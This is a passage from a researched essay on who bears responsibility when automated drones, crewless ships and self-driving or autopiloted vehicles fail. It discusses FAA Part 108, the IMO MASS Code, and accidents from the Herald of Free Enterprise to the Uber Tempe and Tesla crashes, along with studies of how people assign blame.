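The proposal also separates the authority and responsibility that rule 91.3 joins. A company's drone is carrying a parcel to a house eight miles away when a headwind drains the battery. The software chooses a field to land in, and the drone hits a man. If the company were flying under a Part 107 waiver, investigators would start with the remote pilot in command. She would have had a duty to check the weather and the battery before take-off, and the FAA could suspend her certificate if she hadn't.

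Under Part 108, the company would have to answer first, and it could lose its permit. The operations supervisor would have to explain why the company was flying in that wind, although he may have been at home asleep. The coordinator would have to explain what she did about the battery warning. She is partly to blame if it appeared two minutes before the landing and she ignored it, but if it appeared only five seconds before, she had no time to use her authority to intervene.

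Holding the company responsible makes sense because it chose the drone, the route and the number of staff, so it had more influence over the accident than any individual on duty that day. It can also change those things for every later flight. But the coordinator may be an easy person to blame, because she was the only human watching.

### More than a million comments

By January 2026, the Federal Register had recorded 1,025,014 comments on the proposal. FLYING, an aviation magazine, describes a wide divide between pilots and the drone industry. Some in the industry also criticized removing the pilot.

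DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally" opposed removing the remote pilot. It argued that jobs such as chief pilot and director of operations had ensured accountability for decades, and that "flight coordinator" was an ambiguous new term without the same rigour. At the least, it wanted the FAA to rename the job and require training like that of control-room specialists at air ambulance companies.

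In a comment that DroneXL summarised, Pilot Institute similarly pointed out that airline dispatchers, who also help to manage flights from the ground, need 200 hours of training, while flight coordinators would need no certificate. The comparison is imperfect because a dispatcher's mistake can endanger a plane full of passengers, while a delivery drone carries none. It is more persuasive for the heaviest drones, which could kill someone on the ground or bring down a small aircraft. Pilot Institute has a commercial interest in keeping certificates because it sells courses for them. Its comment also warned that the proposal would favour large companies over the small operators who now fly under Part 107.

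A counter-proposal that DroneXL published would keep both systems. Simple, low-risk flights under human control would still require only a remote pilot in command, not an operations supervisor or flight coordinator. This makes sense for a surveyor who owns one drone, since under Part 108 she would have to be the company, the supervisor and the coordinator.

Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* makes the opposite criticism, that some permit holders would need one supervisor for every drone, even if the drones flew themselves.

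Pilots of crewed aircraft were more worried about collisions. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone in many places. AOPA (2025) objected and asked the FAA to keep basing right of way on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the comments of the main airline pilots' union, which also considered the proposal a risk to crewed aircraft.

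This dispute matters for responsibility as well as safety. When a drone has no pilot, somebody still has to avoid a collision, and the proposal would sometimes give that duty to the pilot of the other aircraft. A crop-dusting pilot flying low over a field may have little chance of spotting a small drone in time. If she can't see it, she can't give way to it as the proposal would require, and she would suffer the consequences of a collision herself.

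In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period with a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The agency asked for more views on right of way and on the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, but not on dropping the pilot. This suggests that objections to dropping the pilot troubled the agency less, although it could still change the personnel rules.

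As of 3 December 2026, the White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the final Part 108 rule since 10 July, Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule, but the agency missed that date, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, Part 107 flights need a remote pilot in command.

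### A named executive with a budget

In addition to a pilot in command for each flight, EU rules require each airline to appoint an "accountable manager", often the chief executive, with the authority to ensure that the company can finance all its activities and carry them out in line with the regulations. The accountable manager must also set up and maintain the company's system for finding and controlling risks. Under this manager, the airline nominates others to manage flight operations, crew training, ground operations and keeping the aircraft airworthy. American airlines have a close equivalent, the "accountable executive", who must control the money and staff the operation needs.

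The role covers decisions that a pilot cannot make. A captain can refuse to take off in a faulty aircraft, but she can't hire more mechanics or replace an ageing fleet. Many accidents begin with such decisions, made months before the flight.

If the parcel drone came down because its battery was three years old, for example, the coordinator may have asked for new batteries and the finance department may have refused. She could have grounded that one drone, perhaps at some risk to her job, but only someone who controlled the budget could have replaced the batteries in the whole fleet. Because an accountable manager answers for both the safety staff and the finance staff, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that one wanted to spend the money and the other refused.

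The role also works better for large fleets. One person may be unable to watch a thousand drones but can still decide how many coordinators to pay for, and stop the flights when there are too few coordinators.

An accountable manager cannot replace a pilot's judgement in the moment, and every European airline flight still has a pilot in command. She depends on reports from staff, so if they are afraid to send them, she will not know about the batteries. Being accountable for the system does not make her guilty of every failure in it.

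An accountable manager's responsibility is real only if she controls the money. A drone company may be a small subsidiary whose parent has to approve every large purchase. If the parent refuses her request for new batteries, she holds the title, but the power that is supposed to come with it belongs to somebody whose name the regulator may not have.

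## What does the master answer for when a ship has no crew?

At sea, the responsible human is the master, the person in command of the ship. Seaways' *MASS*, an article for ships' officers, describes the master's authority as "supreme and overriding". That authority covers the navigation, the cargo, the crew and the rescue of anyone in trouble nearby, and a master may hold it for months, compared with a few hours for a pilot in command of a flight.

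Under Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the oceans, a ship's flag state (the country that registers it) must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship and ensure that a qualified master is in charge. Under Article 98, the flag state must require its masters to help people in danger at sea, if they can do so without seriously endangering their own ship or the people on it. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 allows only the flag state or the master's own country to prosecute her, and only the country that issued her certificate to withdraw it.

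The diplomats who wrote these articles had a master on the bridge in mind. But Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that what matters is whether the flag state's arrangements produce qualified and effective control, and that Article 94 does not make the bridge the legal source of command.

A master also works for a company, which usually wants the ship to arrive on time. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which is compulsory for most commercial ships, therefore requires the company to establish that the master has "overriding authority" over decisions about safety and pollution. She can refuse to follow a schedule that would take the ship through a storm. As in aviation, the person who has the responsibility also has the authority. The ISM Code owes much to a disaster in which the master had the authority to stay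 in port but did not know he needed to.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour, killing 193 people.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were closed, thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and left for the bridge. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from there. Under the company's procedures, he could assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

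A light on the bridge could have shown the master that the doors were open. A sister ship had sailed with open doors in 1983, also because an assistant bosun was asleep. In 1985, one of the company's captains suggested fitting such lights, but managers ashore treated the idea as a joke. One asked in a memo whether the captains needed an indicator to tell them if the man on the doors was awake and sober. The company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

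The official inquiry found Lewry, the chief officer and the assistant bosun at fault. It suspended Lewry's certificate for a year and the chief officer's for two. It also blamed the company, which it said was infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness". The directors had not understood that they were responsible for managing the ships safely, and managers ashore had taken little notice of what the masters told them.

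Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the crime. But to convict it, prosecutors had to prove that somebody senior enough to count as the company's "controlling mind" was personally guilty, and they could not add together the smaller failings of several managers. In October 1990 the judge found the evidence too weak and directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun. Parliament replaced the "controlling mind" test for corporate manslaughter in 2007.

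The inquiry suspended Lewry's certificate for a year because he was the master, and it had good reason to hold him responsible for taking a ship to sea without knowing whether its doors were shut. But suspending him did nothing about the managers who had dismissed the idea of door indicator lights.

### The designated person ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the ISM Code in 1993 and made it compulsory in stages from 1998. The Code requires every shipping company to designate at least one person on land with "direct access to the highest level of management". This "designated person ashore" monitors each ship's safety and ensures that the ship gets adequate resources and support.

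The post was meant to restore communication between the ships and the boardroom. If the *Herald*'s owner had employed a designated person in 1985, the captain could have sent her his request for lights, and she could have taken it straight to the chief executive. He would have had to approve or refuse a cheap safety device, and investigators could later have learned his decision.

The designated person would still have had less power than an airline's accountable manager, who must have the authority to pay for safety. Someone in her role has access to whoever controls the money, but may not control any herself. She is also an employee, and may hesitate to tell the chief executive something he doesn't want to hear.

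The evidence on whether the post works is mixed. An expert group that reported to IMO in 2005 found benefits at companies that had embraced the ISM Code, but could not show from its data that the Code had caused a general improvement in safety. The companies that embraced it may have been the ones that already had good safety cultures.

The sinking of the American cargo ship *El Faro* in 2015 shows one limit of the post. The captain sailed towards a hurricane near the Bahamas. On the last morning he telephoned the designated person and reached his voicemail, then called an answering service, which took several minutes to connect them. The ship sank about half an hour after they spoke, and all 33 people on board died. Investigators mainly blamed the captain's decisions, but they also found the company's oversight and safety management system inadequate. Nobody ashore was systematically comparing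 the ship's route with the storm. The captain had a direct line to the designated person, but by the time he used it, people on land could do almost nothing.

### A master who isn't on the ship

Crewless shipping is still rare, but trials are becoming more common. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* has operated under human supervision since 2022, according to Kasimatis in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article from the ship certification company DNV.

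IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets the rules for such ships. IMO adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and countries have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. It covers cargo ships, and the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, roughly that of a small coastal freighter. The technology has to supplement or replace work that people on board would otherwise do, so a good autopilot is not enough to bring a ship under the MASS Code.

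The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", so in that sense software can be responsible for steering. A person remains responsible for the ship as a whole. Paragraph 8.7.3 calls for "a human master responsible for a MASS, regardless of the mode of operation", who should have the means to intervene when necessary. This is the strong version of the demand for a responsible human, though the Code is voluntary and so uses "should" throughout.

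The master may work from a remote operations centre, an office from which people can run some or all of the ship's functions, but if anyone is on board the ship, she should be too. Read literally, this rule would require her to be on board a crewless ship hundreds of miles away once it had rescued people from a sinking yacht. The chapter on rescue suggests that she would stay ashore, because it calls for equipment that lets survivors talk to the centre.

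Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for a ship at any time. Before a master ashore takes over, she should have enough time and help to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. Control should be possible from only one place at a time, and both the ship and the centre should display which place that is. These conditions prevent two masters from each believing that the other is in command. They also protect the incoming master from becoming responsible for a ship that is seconds from a collision.

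The ship's software may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change one without the master's approval. The override for the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system, and able to give a human control immediately. If the steering software freezes, for example, a stop button that depends on it won't work.

Companies should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct everything the ship, its software and its remote operators did. Thirty days is a reasonable minimum for collisions, which people notice immediately, but it would be too short for online agents, whose incidents often go unnoticed for longer.

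Remote operators should meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers and have extra training in remote work. This is much stricter than the American proposal for drone flight coordinators.

Working from an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, asks how a ship can be autonomous, meaning that it works without human intervention, if the same rules require human oversight. This contradiction is partly verbal, because software can steer for six hours without help while somebody remains able to stop it. But there is also a practical problem, because the adopted Code expects the people responsible to be "always" able and prepared to take over the software's functions. If companies take that seriously, they will need people watching almost as closely as officers on a bridge do, and will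 save little by taking the crew off, but if they don't, the master's responsibility will be only formal.

Friedman also points out that the Law of the Sea Convention defines pollution as something humans cause, so a spill from a fully autonomous ship might fall outside the definition. This problem seems less serious, because the treaty covers pollution that people cause "directly or indirectly", and a company that sends out a ship full of fuel is at least an indirect cause of the spill.

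### How many ships can one master have?

Each ship should have only one master at a time, but the Code's chapter on manning does not limit a master to one ship. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft submission to IMO from Germany, the UK, the international shipmasters' federation and others. According to the draft, an IMO working group had supported in principle letting one master be responsible for several ships, but nobody had yet discussed the conditions in detail. Its sponsors wanted to keep the existing requirements for the time being and study the question once the voluntary code was in use.

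The adopted Code covers centres that operate several ships. Such a centre should have a separate document for each ship, setting out the minimum staff needed to run that ship safely. It should also have an overall plan for watches and other tasks, approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents. If the centre adds a second ship, the flag state may have to reconsider the assumptions behind its approval. Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship, and operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk.

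These are sensible precautions, but they leave the number to each flag state. The draft submission had also proposed a safeguard against overburdening remote operators with too many systems and screens. The adopted chapter on manning has no such sentence, although it includes instructions for companies to account for fatigue and design watches that keep people attentive.

### The capability gap

Philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, but Leite Neves da Luz thinks "capability gap" describes the danger at sea more precisely. A company can name a master without giving her the information, time, authority and means to do her job, which is very close to nominal responsibility. The master may be easy to identify, but he shows that the gap could arise because her command depends on other people for sensors, satellite links, software, company procedures and the flag state's approval.

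He finds four dimensions of control in the MASS Code:

- The epistemic dimension concerns what the master knows. She needs accurate, timely and intelligible information about the ship, its surroundings and the reasons for what the software does or proposes. She does not need to follow every step of its calculations, as long as she can judge whether to rely on the result.
- The temporal dimension concerns whether she has time to act. A slow link or a badly designed screen can use up the seconds in which an override would have worked.
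- The organisational dimension concerns who may decide what. Clear lines of authority have to connect the master, the remote operators, anyone on board, the company and the centre.
- The evidentiary dimension concerns what people can reconstruct afterwards, including whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene.

Leite Neves da Luz presents this as a way of reading the Code, not as a new legal test. The Code deals mainly with operational responsibility and does not settle who pays for damage or who is guilty of a crime. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that, at the session that adopted the Code, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, and IMO's Legal Committee has its own work programme on autonomous ships.

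His argument improves on the usual debate because a company or a regulator can narrow a capability gap, for instance by installing a second satellite link or hiring another master. But if a master could not have prevented a collision, she is not at fault for it, and perhaps no other individual is either. A large enough capability gap can therefore create the responsibility gap that naming a master was supposed to close.

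### Three ships and a broken link

Suppose a master in an operations centre in Bergen is responsible for three crewless cargo ships, an arrangement the flag states have approved. At 02:10, the software on the first ship detects a fishing boat turning across its path, four minutes away. The software plans to slow the ship and keep it on course. At 02:11, a detector reports smoke in the second ship's engine room. At 02:12, the third ship loses its main satellite link, and the backup fails too.

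The third ship should operate on its own for a while. The MASS Code calls for a connection that survives any single failure, but this ship has had two, so it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned and tested, such as stopping in open water. The master is still responsible for the ship but cannot send it instructions, so she will not be able to move it if the designers chose a bad place to stop.

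She turns to the fire. Under the Code, when an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. She confirms the fire on camera, closes the ventilation and releases the extinguishing gas, which takes six minutes.

A remote operator at the next desk can take the first ship's alerts meanwhile, but this does not make him its master. To transfer command properly, the master would need a qualified replacement with time to understand the situation, and only a couple of minutes are left. The operator thinks the ship should turn but isn't sure he may overrule the software, so he tries to get the master's attention. The IMO committee had considered writing separate provisions on delegating a master's tasks and decided that it did not need any at this stage. At 02:14 the ship hits the fishing boat and throws two men into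 the water.

Article 98 now requires the master to organise the men's rescue. The third ship is two miles away, but nobody can tell it to go there. The first ship can help only if its builders fitted rescue equipment that the men can use without a crew's help. Leite Neves da Luz uses this duty to show how a capability gap can become a breach of international law. Appointing a master does not satisfy Article 98 if the ship and the centre cannot carry out a rescue.

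Each of his four dimensions matters to the investigation. The master's screen showed the fishing boat but not why the software ranked slowing down above turning. She had four minutes before the collision, and the fire took up most of them. Her colleague had the time but did not know whether he had the authority. The logs show which alert appeared on which screen and when, so investigators can use them to prove that she was fighting a fire on one ship when another hit the boat.

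She was formally responsible for the first ship throughout. She could have stopped it at 02:10, but by 02:12 she was responsible for it largely in name. The managers who put three ships under one master, and the officials who approved the arrangement, could have prevented this by requiring a second master on each shift, already familiar with all three ships, who could take command of one as soon as another had an emergency.

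If the company blamed her for the collision, she would have a strong defence. It would be weaker if she had told the company she could manage three ships without help, or if she had seen the fishing boat before the fire started and ignored it.

### Flags of convenience

A master answers to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Under a flag of convenience, that country has hardly any other connection to the ship, and the owner often chooses it for lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, and private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

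The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively and does not give other countries grounds to refuse to recognise a ship's registration. A ship can therefore be properly registered in a country that its owner has never visited.

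The registry may not show who ultimately owns a ship, either. When the tanker *Erika* broke up off the French coast in December 1999, its registered owner was a Maltese company. Two Liberian companies held its shares, and a shipowner based in London was behind them.

Some open registries have good records when ports inspect their ships, and a port can detain an unsafe ship whatever its flag, because the ship has to dock somewhere. Registration provides a name and a country to start from, but the ship's safety depends on whether anyone behind that name or in that country checks it.

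Remote command can involve another country. Suppose a Liberian ship has a Filipino master who works from a control centre in Bergen. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 seems to allow only Liberia or the Philippines to prosecute her, although she made her decisions in Norway and the centre's computers are there. The drafters had no reason to consider a master who was never at sea, so Norwegian courts might read the article less strictly. Liberia would also have to supervise the centre in Norway to exercise the effective control that Article 94 demands.

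### From voluntary to compulsory

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a compulsory version of the MASS Code. In December 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to work out a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which countries and companies will report how the voluntary code works in practice. IMO plans to use those reports when it works on the compulsory code in 2028. It expects to adopt the compulsory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

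Several delegations considered these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the committee's report. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, though it may revisit that target. It had already fallen slightly behind because it ran out of time in May to discuss the framework for the experience-building phase.

Companies' reports from this phase will matter more than the number of voyages they complete. Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to test handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He argues that regulators may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from routine trips, because such incidents show when a master can no longer use their authority. Companies may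 be reluctant to report these incidents voluntarily, particularly if they hope to put more ships under each master.

Kasimatis, whose employer sells certification for autonomous ships, says one open question is how to divide responsibility between the ship, the master and the operations centre. If the compulsory code limits how many ships one master may command, the limit will need to reflect how many she can handle when several go wrong at once, not the dozen she could probably watch on a quiet night.

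## When has the named human taken the blame for the machine?

The master in Bergen is invented, but real operators have taken the blame for failures of automated systems since at least the 1970s. Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In the accidents that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, the nearest human operator takes the blame, and people still regard the technology as sound.

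### How the blame reaches the operator

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made it worse, but the clogged pipe that started it had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running.

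The mismatch between control and blame builds up over years, while the law stays the same. Designers automate the routine work, often promising that the machine will be safer than a person. The human still has to handle emergencies, but now gets little practice for them. American aviation rule 91.3, which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, kept its wording for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. Control is now spread across many people and machines, but responsibility, in Elish's words, "has not scaled accordingly".

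Certification can also shift blame onto the human. Under the standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot takes over and crashes, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Elish thinks the term means more than "scapegoat" because nobody has to intend the misplaced blame. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her paper uses a few famous accidents she picked to examine how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States. It explains how an operator can end up with too much of the blame, but not how often that happens or what courts do about it.

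### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

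| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
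| 1.2 | Changes back to "bicycle", finds a collision imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The system detected something more than five seconds before the crash. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system gave Vasquez no warning during that second, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

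Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

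The investigators also found many problems at Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its standard system active, varying how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

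Uber had reason to expect both failures that combined that night. It taught its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, but the software it tested on city streets made no allowance for them. In the year before the crash, it also caught 18 safety drivers using their phones, and it fired nine and retrained nine. Yet it rarely checked the camera footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received an award for her performance.

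The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame through these findings, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors had to decide about blame separately. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it referred the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office did not explain why. A plausible reason is that it is much easier to connect a death to a driver who looks away than to a manager who removed a second crew member months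 before. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also wanted the police to look further into what Vasquez could have seen. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced a criminal charge.

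Vasquez could have prevented the death, so she was partly to blame. But Uber could have prevented it in several ways, such as keeping the second crew member or checking the footage, and its choices affected every car it tested, not just hers. The criminal case therefore blamed someone who was at fault but left out the company, which had more chances to prevent the crash.

### Air France 447

When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left two junior pilots flying by hand while the captain was on his rest break. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the aircraft stalled. The wings soon reached such a steep angle that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.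 The captain returned too late to work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

In 2012, French investigators reported a combination of causes, including the sensors, the design of the warnings, and the crew's training and response. Elish found that American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew this type of sensor could ice up. Replacement of the sensors had begun, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

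The pilots were dead, so prosecutors could only pursue the companies. In April 2023 a Paris court found that Airbus and Air France had both been negligent but acquitted them of involuntary manslaughter, because it was not certain that their negligence had caused the crash. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum, €225,000. They could still appeal to France's highest court.

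The pilots could have saved the aircraft with a standard manoeuvre, so it is fair to say they made a serious mistake. But Airbus could have replaced the sensors sooner, and Air France could have trained its crews for this failure at high altitude. At first, the public blamed the pilots far too much and the companies far too little, given what each could have done to prevent the crash. The courts corrected much of this, but they took 17 years, and the fine was tiny for companies of that size.

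### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive pointed out that pilots had not completely followed the recommended procedures. This was a poor defence, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

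Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the model. Forkner had dealt with the regulators who decided how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from the regulators that the software could activate in far more situations than they had been told. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

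Boeing made a $2.5 billion deal in 2021 to defer a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the case at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

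Forkner could perhaps have prompted regulators to ask more questions, but he did not design the software that relied on one sensor. The engineers and managers who designed or approved it had much more power to prevent the crashes, and none of them stood trial. The right company paid the financial penalties, but the individual charged was an employee whose name was on the correspondence with the regulator. Anyone whose job is to be the official contact faces that risk.

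### Two Tesla crashes

In the Tesla cases there was less doubt that the driver had done something wrong. In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was supposed to stay attentive while using Autopilot. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, was convicted, and in 2023 received two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

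Aziz Riad could have braked, so convicting him was reasonable. But Tesla could have done more to make sure drivers were watching the road. Elish recounts that in 2015 Elon Musk said the system was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Two years before the Gardena crash, the NTSB responded to a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida by asking six carmakers, including Tesla, for better ways to detect inattentive drivers.

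In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury considered the fault of both the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

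Tesla blamed McGee alone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold it. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

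Of these cases, the Florida one comes closest to matching blame with the power to prevent harm, whether or not a third is the right share. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and can only consider the defendants prosecutors charge. The Florida jury could divide the fault by percentage and assign a share to McGee, although he had already settled and was no longer a defendant.

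### The master of the *Solong*

On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* ran into an anchored tanker full of jet fuel off the east coast of England. One of the *Solong*'s sailors, Mark Angelo Pernia, died. The master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on the bridge with the autopilot on, and the tanker had been visible on his radar for more than half an hour. He told the court that he pressed the wrong button when he tried to switch to manual steering.

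The *Solong* had an alarm that sounds if nobody on the bridge responds for a while, but it was switched off. Motin had not posted a lookout, and when the steering failed to respond, he did not call for help or try an emergency stop. In February 2026 a London jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

Motin took the blame, and he was also the person best placed to prevent the collision. He had the information, the time and the authority to avoid the tanker, and as master he could also have arranged a lookout. A better switch might have helped too, and a careful shipowner would want to know whether its masters leave the alarm on.

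### Do people blame the human by default?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people naturally blame a human driver more than an automated car. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most of the stories, one driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to correct any mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

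When the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, as happened in Tempe, they blamed the human more than the machine for the same kind of mistake. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies, which had 786 and 779 participants.

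Most of the gap came from lower ratings for the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car with no human driver received a blame rating of 75.6 when it hit the pedestrian. The rating fell to 59.5 when the car made the same mistake with a human supervisor who also failed to act.

The gap was much smaller in some later studies, at about 11 points when 375 people read the stories as realistic newspaper articles and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The 2.6-point gap was still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to explain why prosecutors in Arizona charged one person and no company. Participants also knew the crashes were invented, and the first two studies took place in 2017, when few people had seen a driverless car.

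Awad and his co-authors worry that juries will go too easy on manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may have to make up for this. The Benavides jury did hold the manufacturer partly responsible, though it assigned the driver the larger share of the blame.

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published a direct replication, and related studies have produced conflicting results. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that people held the driver mainly responsible even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports the opposite result from a study led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin,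 Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers and found that people blamed the automated cars more, however difficult the situation was.

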